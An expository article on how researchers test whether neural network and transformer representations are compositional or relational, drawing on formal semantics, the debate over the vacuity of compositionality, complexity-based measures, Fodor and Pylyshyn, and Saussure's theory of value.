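# Testing whether neural network representations have compositional or relational structure

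## What is being tested, and in what kind of system

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words but describe different events. A neural network that tells them apart must therefore encode how the words fit together as well as which words are present. The network's representation of an input is the vector, or list of numbers, made up of its activations at a given stage of processing. These vectors may have compositional structure, meaning that the network builds the vector for a whole from the vectors for its parts by some regular operation. They may also have relational structure, meaning that a vector's content comes from its position relative to other vectors, close to some and far from others. The systems of most interest are transformers, the design behind practically all current language models, though researchers have run some of the best-controlled tests on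 small purpose-built networks and on vision models.

### Tokens, layers and vectors

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens. Common words are single tokens, while rare words are split into fragments. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of "linguistics", which is split into "ling", "u" and "istics" for GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. This complicates any discussion of parts, because tokens only sometimes match the units of grammar.

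Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, learned during training. A text enters the network as a sequence of these vectors, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for the vector at each position and adds it to that vector, so the vector that leaves the last layer reflects the token's context as well as its identity.

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights by matching that token's vector against the others, then adds to that vector a weighted sum of transformed copies of the others. In a toy calculation for "the cat is sitting" in *Semantics and Deep Learning* (Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, 2024), "the" takes nearly all of its update from "cat", and "sitting" takes all of its update from "is". A feedforward step then passes each vector separately through a small network that includes a nonlinear operation,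 meaning one whose output for a sum of two inputs need not equal the sum of the two outputs. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 attention units in each, 9,216 in total, which is far too many for anyone to work out the structure by inspection.

Such a model learns by predicting the next token of a text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Nobody programs grammar into the model, and the training data doesn't label subjects or objects, so researchers have to test after training whether the model's vectors encode which words are subjects and which are objects.

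Researchers also have to choose which vector to examine. In the toy example, a token's vector can depend on later tokens, as it can in some models. In GPT-style models, it can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the vector for "cats" in "cats chase dogs" cannot reflect what the cats do. To get one vector for the whole sentence, researchers often use the one at the last token, while others sum or average the vectors at all positions. Whether a claim about "the representation of the sentence" holds can depend on this choice.

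### Angles and directions

The usual way to compare two vectors is to measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u\cdot v$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. A small invented table in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) shows how this number could plausibly track meaning. Each row lists how often a word appears near each of three other words.

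| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

The cosine is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". According to *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2010), cosines between vectors from real text correlate substantially with people's judgements of similarity.

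Cosine similarity, however, depends on how each column is scaled. Dividing every number in the "bark" column by ten raises the cosine between "dog" and "cat" from 0.61 to 0.99, although the table still holds the same information. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Rotating the whole space or rescaling it uniformly preserves cosines, but stretching it along only some axes can change them. At certain places inside a transformer, that kind of stretching can leave the network's behavior unchanged. Attention compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors, so one can stretch all the queries along an axis and shrink all the keys along it to compensate, and every output stays the same. The angle between two queries therefore depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent ways of writing the parameters. This particular argument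 does not apply to the vectors that pass from layer to layer.

Much research on the insides of language models also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in vector space and that these directions add together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a pivotal insight of the field, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) gives essentially the same definition. The best-known illustration comes from word2vec, a pre-transformer method from 2013 that learns one fixed vector per word. In its vector space, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is nearest to "queen", and the step from "walk" to "walked" runs parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam".

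Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims, and it is worth having the members apart before looking at any evidence:

- A change in one concept shifts the vector by a roughly constant offset, $h_b-h_a\approx v$. The "king" and "queen" arithmetic is a case of this.
- A weighted sum of the vector's entries, $w^\top h$, recovers the property. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of reading from a model's representation how probable it is that the output will be in French.
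- The vector is a sum of feature directions $W_i$, each present to some degree $x_i$, so that $h=b+\sum_i x_iW_i$.

The direction used to read a concept from a vector may differ from the direction in which to push the vector to change that concept. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but stretching the space along an axis lengthens an offset along that axis and shrinks the matching readout weight. A linear representation can also have more than one dimension. Some models arrange the days of the week or the months in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

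### Why adding up the words is not enough

If directions add, the obvious way to get a vector for a phrase is to add the vectors of its words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" lies close to the vector for "Volga River". Its explanation is that the entries of a word vector relate to the logarithms of the probabilities of neighbouring words, so adding two vectors amounts to multiplying two sets of probabilities. The result favours contexts that suit both words. Abzianidze and colleagues note that plain sums have performed comparably to more elaborate methods in practice.

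For the two sentences about cats and dogs, though, the sum is useless:

$$\vec{\text{cats}}+\vec{\text{chase}}+\vec{\text{dogs}}=\vec{\text{dogs}}+\vec{\text{chase}}+\vec{\text{cats}}$$

Adding word vectors ignores word order, so two sentences with the same words in a different order get the same vector, and no later computation on that vector can recover which sentence it came from. *Challenges for Distributional Compositional Semantics* (2012) makes the same point with "John hit Mary" and "Mary hit John".

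One repair is to weight each position differently, for example by counting the subject more than the object. *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) points out that "John drank wine" and "wine drank John" then get different vectors. But a weighted sum still can't represent how a word like "no" affects the words around it, as Abzianidze and colleagues illustrate by comparing "no" with "some". In any weighted sum, replacing "dog" with "animal" adds the same vector to "some dog" as to "no dog". Yet "some dog barked" entails "some animal barked", whereas "no animal barked" entails "no dog barked".

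Transformers receive information about order separately. In the original design, the input at each position is the token's vector plus a vector that marks the position. This alone doesn't solve the problem, because the total for both sentences is still the three word vectors plus $p_1+p_2+p_3$, where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the position vectors. The totals can differ only if word and position interact, which the attention and feedforward steps make possible. (The tensor product representation, one explicit scheme for such interaction, multiplies a vector for each word with a vector for its role and then adds the results.) A transformer can therefore distinguish the two sentences, but its design doesn't determine whether it does so by an operation that works the same way for different nouns or by separate solutions for phrases that were common in its training data.

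### Compositional and relational structure

Under Barbara Partee's definition of compositionality, which is standard in linguistics, what a phrase or sentence means is a function of what its parts mean and how syntax combines them. The definition includes syntax because sentences such as "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same parts but different meanings. For networks, the claim is that a regular operation can produce the vector for "cats chase dogs" from the vectors for its parts, in a way that reflects which is the subject and which is the object. Abzianidze and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often ask the same question about concepts with no language involved, for instance whether a vision model's state for a round, striped object decomposes into something for "round" and something for "striped". How much Partee's definition rules out depends on what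 one accepts as a function.

The relational idea goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. In the *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), he argues that the bond between a word's sound and its concept is arbitrary, and that a word's value comes from its contrasts with the other words of the language. He rejects the view that a language is a list of names for ideas that already exist. Grindrod and colleagues recall his example: English has "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for its meat, while French uses "mouton" for both, so "sheep" and "mouton" differ in value even when a speaker uses them of the same animal. Applied to vectors, the idea is that "sheep" gets its content from its distances to "mutton", "goat", "wool" and the rest. Rotating the whole space changes the coordinates but preserves every distance, so on the relational view it also preserves the content. Grindrod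 and colleagues likewise count only changes in relative distance as relevant when they ask whether unstable meanings would hinder communication.

Below, "relational structure" always refers to the pattern of similarities and differences among representations. People also use "relational" for representations of relations between things, such as the fact that the cats are doing the chasing. A system can have either one without the other. A network could place "cat" near "dog" and both far from "carburettor", yet have no means of recording who chased whom. A database can record who chased whom using arbitrary serial numbers for the animals, in which case similarities between the numbers mean nothing. Encoding who did what to whom is called binding, which ties a filler (cats) to a role (subject). Binding belongs with the compositional question because it is the part of composition that a plain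 sum of word vectors leaves out.

Knowing whether a network's representations are compositional would help explain how it could handle sentences that were not in its training data. Unlike a network that had stored its solutions phrase by phrase, a network with one operation for combining subjects, verbs and objects could apply it to words that never appeared in those roles during training. Abzianidze and colleagues describe compositionality as the mechanism that makes this kind of generalisation possible. Fluent output is not enough to show that a model is compositional, because, as Millière warns, memory and pattern matching over an enormous training set could in principle account for much correct grammar. This is a reason to examine the model's vectors as well as its text.

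The answer also affects what researchers should look for in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. Yao and colleagues note that the linear representation hypothesis underlies most of the field's current tools: probes, which are small models that predict a property from a representation; steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output; and learned dictionaries, which break activations down into sums of feature directions. If representations of wholes are sums of directions, these tools look for the right kind of structure. If roles and fillers interact, a dictionary might list "cat", "dog" and "chase" for both of our sentences without capturing the only difference between them. And if the content lies in the similarities between representations, a single direction carries little information on its own, and it would be better to compare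 whole tables of distances.

Researchers test for compositional or relational structure in several ways. Behavioural tests keep certain combinations out of the training data and check the network's output on them. Probing studies try to read a property such as grammatical role from the activations. Other researchers score how closely a fixed rule predicts a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts, or compare similarity patterns within one model or between models. Some replace a network's vectors with explicit role-and-filler codes and see whether the rest of the network still works. Others intervene on the internal state, for instance by swapping what the model has stored about two characters in a story, and check whether its answers change as predicted.

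## The formal definition of compositionality and what it leaves open

Partee's definition makes the meaning of a whole a function of the meanings of its parts and of the syntax. A function is any pairing that gives exactly one output for each input, so a list of unrelated pairs can qualify as well as a formula. Logicians have shown that the definition therefore allows far more than linguists usually have in mind. Tests on neural networks have the same problem, because a flexible enough function from word vectors to phrase vectors can match almost any set of phrase vectors.

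### The definition on a two-word grammar

The logician Richard Montague gave the standard formal version in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) explains it in terms of a set of expressions, syntactic rules that build longer expressions from shorter ones, and a function $m$ that assigns a meaning to each expression. For every syntactic rule $F$ there must be an operation $G$ on meanings such that

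$$m(F(e_1,\ldots,e_k))=G(m(e_1),\ldots,m(e_k))$$

A mapping with this property is a homomorphism. Building an expression and then interpreting it gives the same result as interpreting the parts and then combining their meanings.

One simple grammar has three nouns ("cats", "lawyers" and "attorneys"), two verbs ("sleep" and "run"), and a single rule, $F$, which makes a sentence by putting a noun in front of a verb. Each noun means a set of individuals, each verb means the set of individuals that do what it describes, and each sentence means either true or false. For all six sentences, $G$ takes the noun's set and the verb's set and returns "true" if every member of the noun's set is also in the verb's set.

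Another version of the definition, which omits $G$, requires that replacing parts of an expression with synonyms never change the meaning of the whole. For example, if "lawyers" and "attorneys" mean the same, then "lawyers sleep" and "attorneys sleep" must mean the same too. Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality*, trace a special case of this requirement to Gottlob Frege in 1892. They also prove that the two versions are equivalent, provided that every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful.

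If $G$ exists, swapping synonyms cannot change a sentence's meaning, because $G$ receives the same two sets for "lawyers sleep" as for "attorneys sleep" and so must return the same answer. Conversely, if swaps never change the meaning, we can construct $G$ as a table. For the set of lawyers and the set of sleepers, we choose any noun that means the first and any verb that means the second, and enter the meaning of their sentence. Choosing "attorneys" instead of "lawyers" gives the same entry because swaps preserve meaning. Repeating this for every pair of meanings completes the table, and nothing in the proof requires its entries to follow a pattern.

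Wilfrid Hodges showed in 2001 that swapping one synonym at a time is as strict a test of compositionality as swapping several at once if synonyms can always stand in the same places. Otherwise, it can be less strict. English may not meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "likely" and "probable" mean much the same, yet "Jacques is probable to leave" is arguably not a meaningful sentence.

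The definition also leaves open which parts count. On the usual, local reading, the meaning of "book thieves steal" depends only on the meanings of "book thieves" and "steal" and on the rule that joins them. If "biblioklepts" means the same as "book thieves", then "biblioklepts steal" must mean the same as "book thieves steal". A weaker, global reading lets the meaning also depend on everything inside the phrase, including the words "book" and "thieves", so the two sentences may differ in meaning. Pagin and Westerståhl argue that the weakest versions would not serve speakers very well, because people would have to learn the meanings of infinitely many complex constructions one by one. A score based on predicting a sentence's vector from its phrases' vectors therefore tests a stricter form of compositionality than a score based on every word and the whole parse tree.

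Even the local version counts some odd cases as compositional. A semantics that gives every expression the same meaning qualifies, because $G$ can always return that meaning. So does one that gives no two expressions the same meaning, because the substitution test has no synonyms to swap. Adding word vectors also qualifies, with addition as $G$. The sum ignores word order, but the definition requires only that the meaning of the whole not vary while the syntax and the meanings of the parts stay fixed.

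### Why almost any assignment of meanings can pass

Suppose someone assigns meanings perversely, so that "lawyers sleep" is true and "attorneys sleep" is false although the two nouns mean the same. No $G$ can produce this. But Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, gives a one-line way round it, which is to replace each meaning with a pair:

$$m'(e)=\langle e,\,m(e)\rangle$$

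The new meaning of "lawyers" is the word "lawyers" paired with the set of lawyers, and the new meaning of "attorneys" is the word "attorneys" paired with that same set. The language no longer contains any synonyms, so it passes the substitution test, and dropping the word from each pair recovers the old meanings.

Westerståhl offers this as a deliberately trivial counterpart to more elaborate theorems. Theo Janssen's 1983 theorem says that for any set of sentences a computer program could list, and any assignment of meanings to them, there is a grammar for those sentences, with matching operations on meanings, that makes the assignment compositional. But this grammar is chosen to fit the meanings and may ignore the division into nouns and verbs. Westerståhl objects that it only makes sense to ask about compositionality when the structure is already given.

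Johan van Benthem reached a similar conclusion while keeping the grammar fixed. Any choice of word meanings and operation $G$ determines the meanings of all longer expressions, so the result is compositional by construction. Westerståhl replies that people also have firm views about what whole sentences mean. He borrows an example from Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, who compare "A man is walking in the park. He whistles" with "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park. He whistles." The two opening sentences are true in the same circumstances, but the two discourses clearly differ in meaning. So if a sentence's meaning is just its truth conditions, no choice of $G$ can give both discourses the right meanings. Groenendijk and Stokhof restored compositionality by adopting a richer account of sentence meaning.

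The best-known theorem is from 1994. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, keeps both the structure and the original meanings, but turns each meaning into a function. Writing $s\cdot t$ for $s$ followed by $t$, he proves that for any $m$ there is a $\mu$ with

$$\mu(s\cdot t)=\mu(s)(\mu(t))\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu(s)(s)=m(s)$$

The new meaning of $s$ is a table with one entry for the old meaning and one for each expression that $s$ can combine with. Zadrozny's example is the idiom "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. In the table for "high", the entry for "wall" gives the usual meaning of "high wall", and the entry for "seas" gives the open sea. The idiom now counts as compositional because the meaning of "high" is defined case by case. Zadrozny concluded that the standard definition is "formally vacuous".

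Westerståhl objects that the theorem no longer concerns the original meanings, because it gives two former synonyms different meanings only to rescue compositionality. Kazmi and Pelletier also criticised Zadrozny's argument in 1998, according to *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* (Lappin and Zadrozny, 2000). Pagin and Westerståhl add that a replacement semantics is of interest only if it agrees with the original in some suitable sense, and they know of no theorem showing that such a replacement always exists.

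These replies seem right about language. The theorems prove that there is always some compositional encoding from which one can recover the original meanings. They leave open whether a particular assignment of meanings on a particular grammar is compositional. For example, "John believes that Fred is a child doctor" might be true while "John believes that Fred is a pediatrician" is false. A defender of compositionality then has to make a substantive claim about English: that the two terms aren't synonyms, that the sentences don't actually differ in truth value, or that belief sentences have hidden structure.

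Zadrozny thought the definition would regain its content if it allowed only certain kinds of function. Requiring the function to be computable is not enough, because his tables can be computable too. He illustrates the restriction with two grammars for numerals. One builds 327 by putting the digit 7 after 32. The value is $10\times 32+7$, and the rule $10x+y$ works for every numeral. The other puts the digit 3 in front of 27. The value is then $3\times 100+27$, where the multiplier depends on how many digits follow the 3, and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values gives the right value for every numeral.

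If the numerals contain no zeros, an unrestricted function can still handle the second grammar, because the value 27 determines that its numeral has two digits. Only a restriction on the functions could rule out the semantics in that case. If zeros are allowed, no function works, even an unrestricted one, because "5" and "05" have the same value but putting a 1 in front of them gives 15 and 105.

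### What this does to a test on a network

For a network, $m(e)$ is the vector for $e$. A researcher might record the vectors for "cats", "sleep", "cats sleep" and other words and two-word sentences, then look for a function $f$ that maps the vectors for two words to the vector for the sentence they form. These vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so two different words practically never get exactly the same one. As in a language without synonyms, $f$ is therefore bound to exist. Even a network that stored an unrelated random vector for every sentence would satisfy the definition.

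This is why the vacuity results matter more for networks than for English. English speakers have opinions about which words are synonyms, and those opinions can conflict with a proposed semantics. Nothing comparable constrains a set of vectors that are all different. Fitting $f$ to a finite sample makes this problem worse. Zadrozny points out that a polynomial of high enough degree can match any desired values on a finite number of expressions. A large neural network used as $f$ has much the same flexibility.

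A transformer can also satisfy the definition trivially. In a GPT-style model, the vector for "sleep" in "cats sleep" already reflects the word "cats". If a researcher uses the last token's vector to represent both the whole sentence and the part "sleep", then $f$ only has to copy its second input. To avoid this, the researcher has to get the vectors for the parts another way, for instance by running each word through the model on its own.

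A meaningful test has to require more than the formal definition does. One option is to restrict the composition function $f$ to a particular form, such as a sum or a linear map, and measure how badly it fits, as scores like tree reconstruction error do. A good fit is informative because a restricted $f$ could easily have failed to fit. A bad fit is harder to interpret, since the network may combine parts by a regular operation that the chosen form can't express.

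Another option is to require $f$ to work on combinations that were not used to fit it. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains why with an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A small language has 10 names and 10 predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them. Another has memorised the meanings of the 100 sentences separately. They agree on every sentence, so testing them on those 100 cannot tell them apart. Evans suggested introducing a new name, $z$, in the sentence $Fz$ and checking whether the speaker then understands $Gz$ and $Hz$. The speaker who knows the rule can work out what these sentences mean, but the one who memorised has no stored meaning for them.

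Benchmarks such as SCAN apply this idea to a network's output. The analogous test for the network's vectors is to fit $f$ on some phrases and use it to predict the vectors of others. Accurate predictions show that the vectors follow a regular pattern, at least over the range of the held-out phrases. They don't show that the network itself computes $f$, because the researcher supplied $f$. Russin and colleagues make the same distinction for people, noting that a language may have a compositional analysis that its speakers don't use.

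### Charging for complexity

A researcher can also allow any function but penalize the representation if the function is complicated. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) builds a definition on this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list of results can output them.

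Let $Z$ be a table with one vector for each of $N$ inputs. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for a compositional $Z$ works in stages. It first describes each vector with a "sentence", meaning a sequence of discrete symbols chosen for efficient compression rather than taken from English. A function $f$ then turns each sentence into a vector, and the program corrects any remaining errors. With $W$ for all the sentences, the compositionality of $Z$ is

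$$C(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W)}=\frac{K(p_w)+K(W\mid p_w)+K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}{K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}$$

The terms are as follows:

- $K(p_w)$ is the complexity of the symbol language, that is, of the rule for how probable each sentence is.
- $K(W\mid p_w)$ is the number of bits needed to write out the sentences once that rule is known. Unusual sentences cost more.
- $K(f)$ is the complexity of the function from sentences to vectors. A lookup table makes it large.
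- $K(Z\mid W,f)$ is the cost of correcting whatever $f$ gets wrong.

The score is high when the vectors express a great deal but a simple function can produce them from their parts. A network that gives every input the same vector scores low because it expresses almost nothing, so this definition excludes one of the odd cases that the homomorphism definition allows. It also excludes arbitrary lookup tables, because each entry makes the function more complex.

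A small invented calculation shows the sizes involved. Suppose there are 10 symbols and every sentence has three, which allows 1,000 sentences. Each sentence vector has 300 numbers of 8 bits each, and the sample contains 10,000 vectors, with all sentences equally likely. In the first representation, each of the 1,000 sentences has its own unrelated vector. In the second, each symbol has a vector of 100 numbers, and $f$ joins three of these end to end. In the third, each symbol has a vector of 300 numbers, and $f$ adds three of these. Assume $f$ makes no errors, and ignore the few bits needed for $p_w$ and for the instruction to join or add.

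| | Unrelated vectors | Joined end to end | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for the sentences | 100,000 | 100,000 | 77,000 |
| Bits for $f$ | 2,400,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| $C(Z)$ | 1.04 | 13.5 | 4.2 |

The lookup table needs 300 times as much storage as the ten short vectors. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that the table grows exponentially with sentence length, while the storage needed to join word vectors depends only on vocabulary size.

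The calculation also shows two weaknesses in the definition. The summed vectors score well above the lookup table, even though they lose word order completely. This loss lowers the numerator because the vectors hold less information, but the definition gives no extra weight to information about who chased whom. The score also depends on sample size. With 100,000 vectors instead of 10,000, the lookup table rises to 1.4 and the joined vectors to about 126, because the description of the sentences gets longer while the description of $f$ stays the same length. Comparing two networks on this measure therefore requires samples of the same size.

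A more basic difficulty is that no program can compute $K$ in general. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings and print the first whose complexity exceeded a million bits. But that program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, a contradiction. In practice, researchers can only use the best compression they find, whose length gives an upper bound on the complexity. Poor compression may mean that the vectors have no simple description, or that they have one that nobody has found.

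Elmoznino and colleagues computed $C(Z)$ exactly only for vectors they had generated themselves with a known program. The scores changed as they expected. For instance, compositionality rose when more words contributed to a vector of fixed size, and fell when whole groups of words, rather than single words, had entries in the table. These results check the definition against intuition, but they don't measure the compositionality of any trained network.

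For real data, the researchers used an easier version in which the sentences are given in advance. To estimate $K(Z\mid W)$, they trained a model to predict vectors from sentences one example at a time and added up its errors. The errors soon shrink if the mapping is regular, because the model can learn it, but stay large if the mapping is arbitrary. In one experiment, two neural networks learned to communicate about objects with attributes comparable to colour and shape. After ordinary training, their messages scored 1, the lowest possible value, which means the mapping between messages and objects was arbitrary. The score was higher when the researchers periodically reset the networks and retrained them on the previous generation's messages.

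Elmoznino and colleagues also compared English image captions with French, Spanish, German and Japanese translations, using a multilingual model's sentence vectors as stand-ins for meanings. The five languages scored about the same, with Japanese slightly ahead. These scores are only relative, because the comparison assumed that all five languages are equally expressive, and they depend on the embedding model as well as the languages. They did not try to estimate the full $C(Z)$, in which the parts come from the vectors themselves, for a trained network. They warn that such an estimate could be sensitive to the researcher's choice of architecture, training settings and amount of data.

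### Fodor and Pylyshyn's stronger demand

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published an influential argument that neural networks have the wrong kind of representation. The argument starts from systematicity, which Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate in *The Philosophy of Language Models* with the observation that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". In a classical symbolic system, both sentences use the same three symbols and the same way of combining them, so a system that can build one can also build the other. But nothing in the basic design of a neural network stops it from learning one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only by implementing a classical symbolic system.

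The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that compositionality can explain systematicity, but that systematic understanding does not entail compositionality. Pagin and Westerståhl add that when a rearrangement of familiar words makes no sense to us, we decide that the sentence is meaningless rather than that our understanding has a gap. Judged that way, human systematicity can never turn out to be less than perfect. The argument from systematicity to compositionality is better read as an inference to the best explanation, which is weaker if another mechanism explains the same abilities.

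Fodor and Pylyshyn also required more than a homomorphism. In a classical system, the symbol for a whole contains the symbols for its parts, so the parts are present whenever the whole is. A computer that stores "A and B" as a string also stores "A", and it can derive "A" by operating on that string. In a simple network, one unit might stand for "A and B" and another for "A", with a connection that lets the first activate the second. This network can also get from "A and B" to "A", but the unit for the whole doesn't contain the unit for the part. A homomorphism could hold for both systems, because it only relates the values that $m$ assigns and doesn't specify whether one value is physically inside another.

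Paul Smolensky replied that a network can hold parts in a distributed form, without giving each part its own place in the vector. In his tensor product representations, the vector for a whole is a sum of patterns, each of which encodes a filler, such as "cats", in a role, such as subject. The pattern for "cats as subject" is spread over many units and overlaps with the pattern for "dogs as object", but suitable operations can recover either of them from the sum.

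Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that such parts are not really there. They argued that only the activations of individual units have effects, and that the patterns that supposedly make up the total are a mathematical description of it. The objection has some force, because a vector can be split up in infinitely many ways. For example, (3, 5) is (3, 0) plus (0, 5), but it is also (1, 4) plus (2, 1), and the sum alone doesn't determine which vectors are the parts. The rest of the network may determine this, however. If later layers respond to one component in a consistent way whatever else is in the vector, that is a good reason to count the component as a part. Researchers can test whether they do by changing the component and observing the result.

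The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many debates about neural networks and the mind concern a separate property, reverse compositionality, where the meaning of the whole determines its structure and the meanings of its parts. Summed word vectors lack this property because they lose word order. Tensor products can have it if the role vectors are sufficiently distinct. Reverse compositionality is probably too strong as a general rule for language, since it would prevent "book thief" and "biblioklept" from being synonyms. For a network, though, it is reasonable to require that "cats" be recoverable as the subject. The earlier problem recurs here, because an unrestricted decoder could recover the subject even from random sentence vectors by looking each one up.

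Research on current language models has not settled the argument. Millière and Buckner conclude from recent studies that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with latent compositional structure, but they regard it as an open question whether such a model implements a classical architecture. Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can therefore interpret these computations as an implementation of symbols, while followers of Smolensky can interpret them as an alternative to symbols.

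## Meaning as position in a system, and whether it can also be compositional

A compositional account derives the meanings of sentences from the meanings of words. Saussure thought it was a mistake to start with individual words and build up a language by adding them together, because the value of each word depends on the others. If he was right, "cats" has no fixed meaning that a rule could use to derive the meaning of "cats chase dogs" until the rest of the vocabulary is fixed too. Philosophers disagree about whether this rules out compositionality.

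### What a word is worth

Saussure explained a word's value by comparing it to a coin's. To know what a five-franc coin is worth, one has to know what it buys, such as a certain amount of bread, and how it compares with other coins, such as a one-franc coin. Similarly, a word can be exchanged for an idea and compared with other words. He called the word's link to the idea its signification and argued that signification alone doesn't determine value. French "redouter", "craindre" and "avoir peur" all express fear, and each limits what the others cover. If "redouter" did not exist, the other two would take over its content. Sanskrit has a separate form for pairs of things, such as eyes, so its plural has a different value from the French plural even though the two usually signify the same thing.

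He made the same claim about sounds. A French speaker can pronounce "r" with the tip of the tongue, or even like the "ch" in German "Bach", and other speakers will still recognise it as an "r". A German speaker can't swap the two, because they are distinct sounds in German. Similarly, any object can replace a lost knight in chess if the players agree to treat it as one. He summarised his view by saying that "in language there are only differences without positive terms". But he limited this to sounds and ideas considered separately, and regarded the pairing of a sound with an idea as a positive fact.

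Saussure distinguished two kinds of relation between words. Syntagmatic relations hold between words that occur together in a sequence, as "cats" and "chase" do in "cats chase dogs". Associative relations hold between a word and other words it calls to mind. French "enseignement" (teaching) calls to mind "enseigner" (to teach), which has the same stem, "changement", which has the same ending, and "éducation", which is close in meaning. Later linguists concentrated on the relation between words that could fill the same place in a sentence, which they called paradigmatic. "Dogs" and "lawyers" are paradigmatically related to "cats" because either could replace it in "cats sleep".

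He also used these relations to explain how a word can have parts. French "défaire" (to undo) divides into "dé-" and "faire" because "refaire" also contains "faire" and "déplacer" also contains "dé-". If every other word with either element vanished from French, "défaire" would be a single unit. Similarly, speakers associate "dix-neuf" (nineteen) with the words for ten and nine, but they have no such parts to associate with "vingt" (twenty). So the founder of the relational view already allowed for composition, though he denied that the value of a whole is ever just the sum of the values of its parts.

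### From neighbouring words to vectors

None of this provided a way to measure value. Language technology eventually adopted a method that goes back to two linguists of the 1950s, Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain. It rests on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Firth's famous version is "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that both men were more cautious than this suggests. Firth treated a word's habitual company as only one of several levels of meaning, and Harris proposed that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution.

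A collection of texts directly records syntagmatic relations, because it shows which words occur near which others. Paradigmatic relations can be inferred from these. "Cat" and "dog" can get similar vectors without ever appearing in the same sentence, as long as both often appear near words like "paws".

Word2vec gets its vectors by prediction instead of counting. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) describes a version in which the network receives a stretch of text with one word missing, averages the vectors of the surrounding words, and predicts the word whose vector is most similar to that average. After each wrong prediction, training adjusts the vectors to make the right word more likely next time. The vectors start as random numbers, so two training runs give "cat" different coordinates. As Musil observes, a single vector therefore has no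 significance outside its model, and only its position among the other vectors can carry meaning.

Following Magnus Sahlgren, Arseniev-Koehler distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the hypothesis. On the weak reading, a word's meaning, whatever that is, correlates with how people use the word. On the strong reading, the meaning is the pattern of use. Only the strong reading agrees with Saussure, but the evidence from word vectors mostly supports the weak one. For example, Arseniev-Koehler cites a finding that the position of occupations between "male" and "female" in a vector space correlates at about 0.9 with the proportion of women in those jobs. This correlation would also appear if the meanings came from somewhere else and shaped how people wrote. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and set it aside.

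### Reading a language model as a system of signs

In *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, Vromen (2024) argues that word2vec gives each word the two sides of a Saussurean sign. The word's form is arbitrary, like a sound, and its vector serves as the concept. If so, a language model could have a meaning for "cat" without any contact with cats.

One problem with this is that Saussure's five-franc coin can be exchanged for bread as well as compared with other coins. In the same way, a word can be exchanged for a concept as well as compared with other words, but a collection of texts contains only the words. A defender can reply that, for Saussure, even the concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts, so the model isn't missing anything. But then the pattern of relations has to fix the content by itself, which is a strong requirement.

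Word2vec's fixed vectors also can't reflect what a pronoun refers to in a particular sentence, or which sense of an ambiguous word is in use. A transformer's vectors can, though Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, still counts transformers as a more sophisticated version of the same distributional approach. In Saussure's terms, the vector that enters the first layer reflects a word's place in the vocabulary, and attention adds its relations to the words around it. "Bank" has a single vector at the input, but after attention its vector might be near "river" in one sentence and near "loan" in another. A claim about a transformer's relational structure therefore has to specify which of these vectors it concerns.

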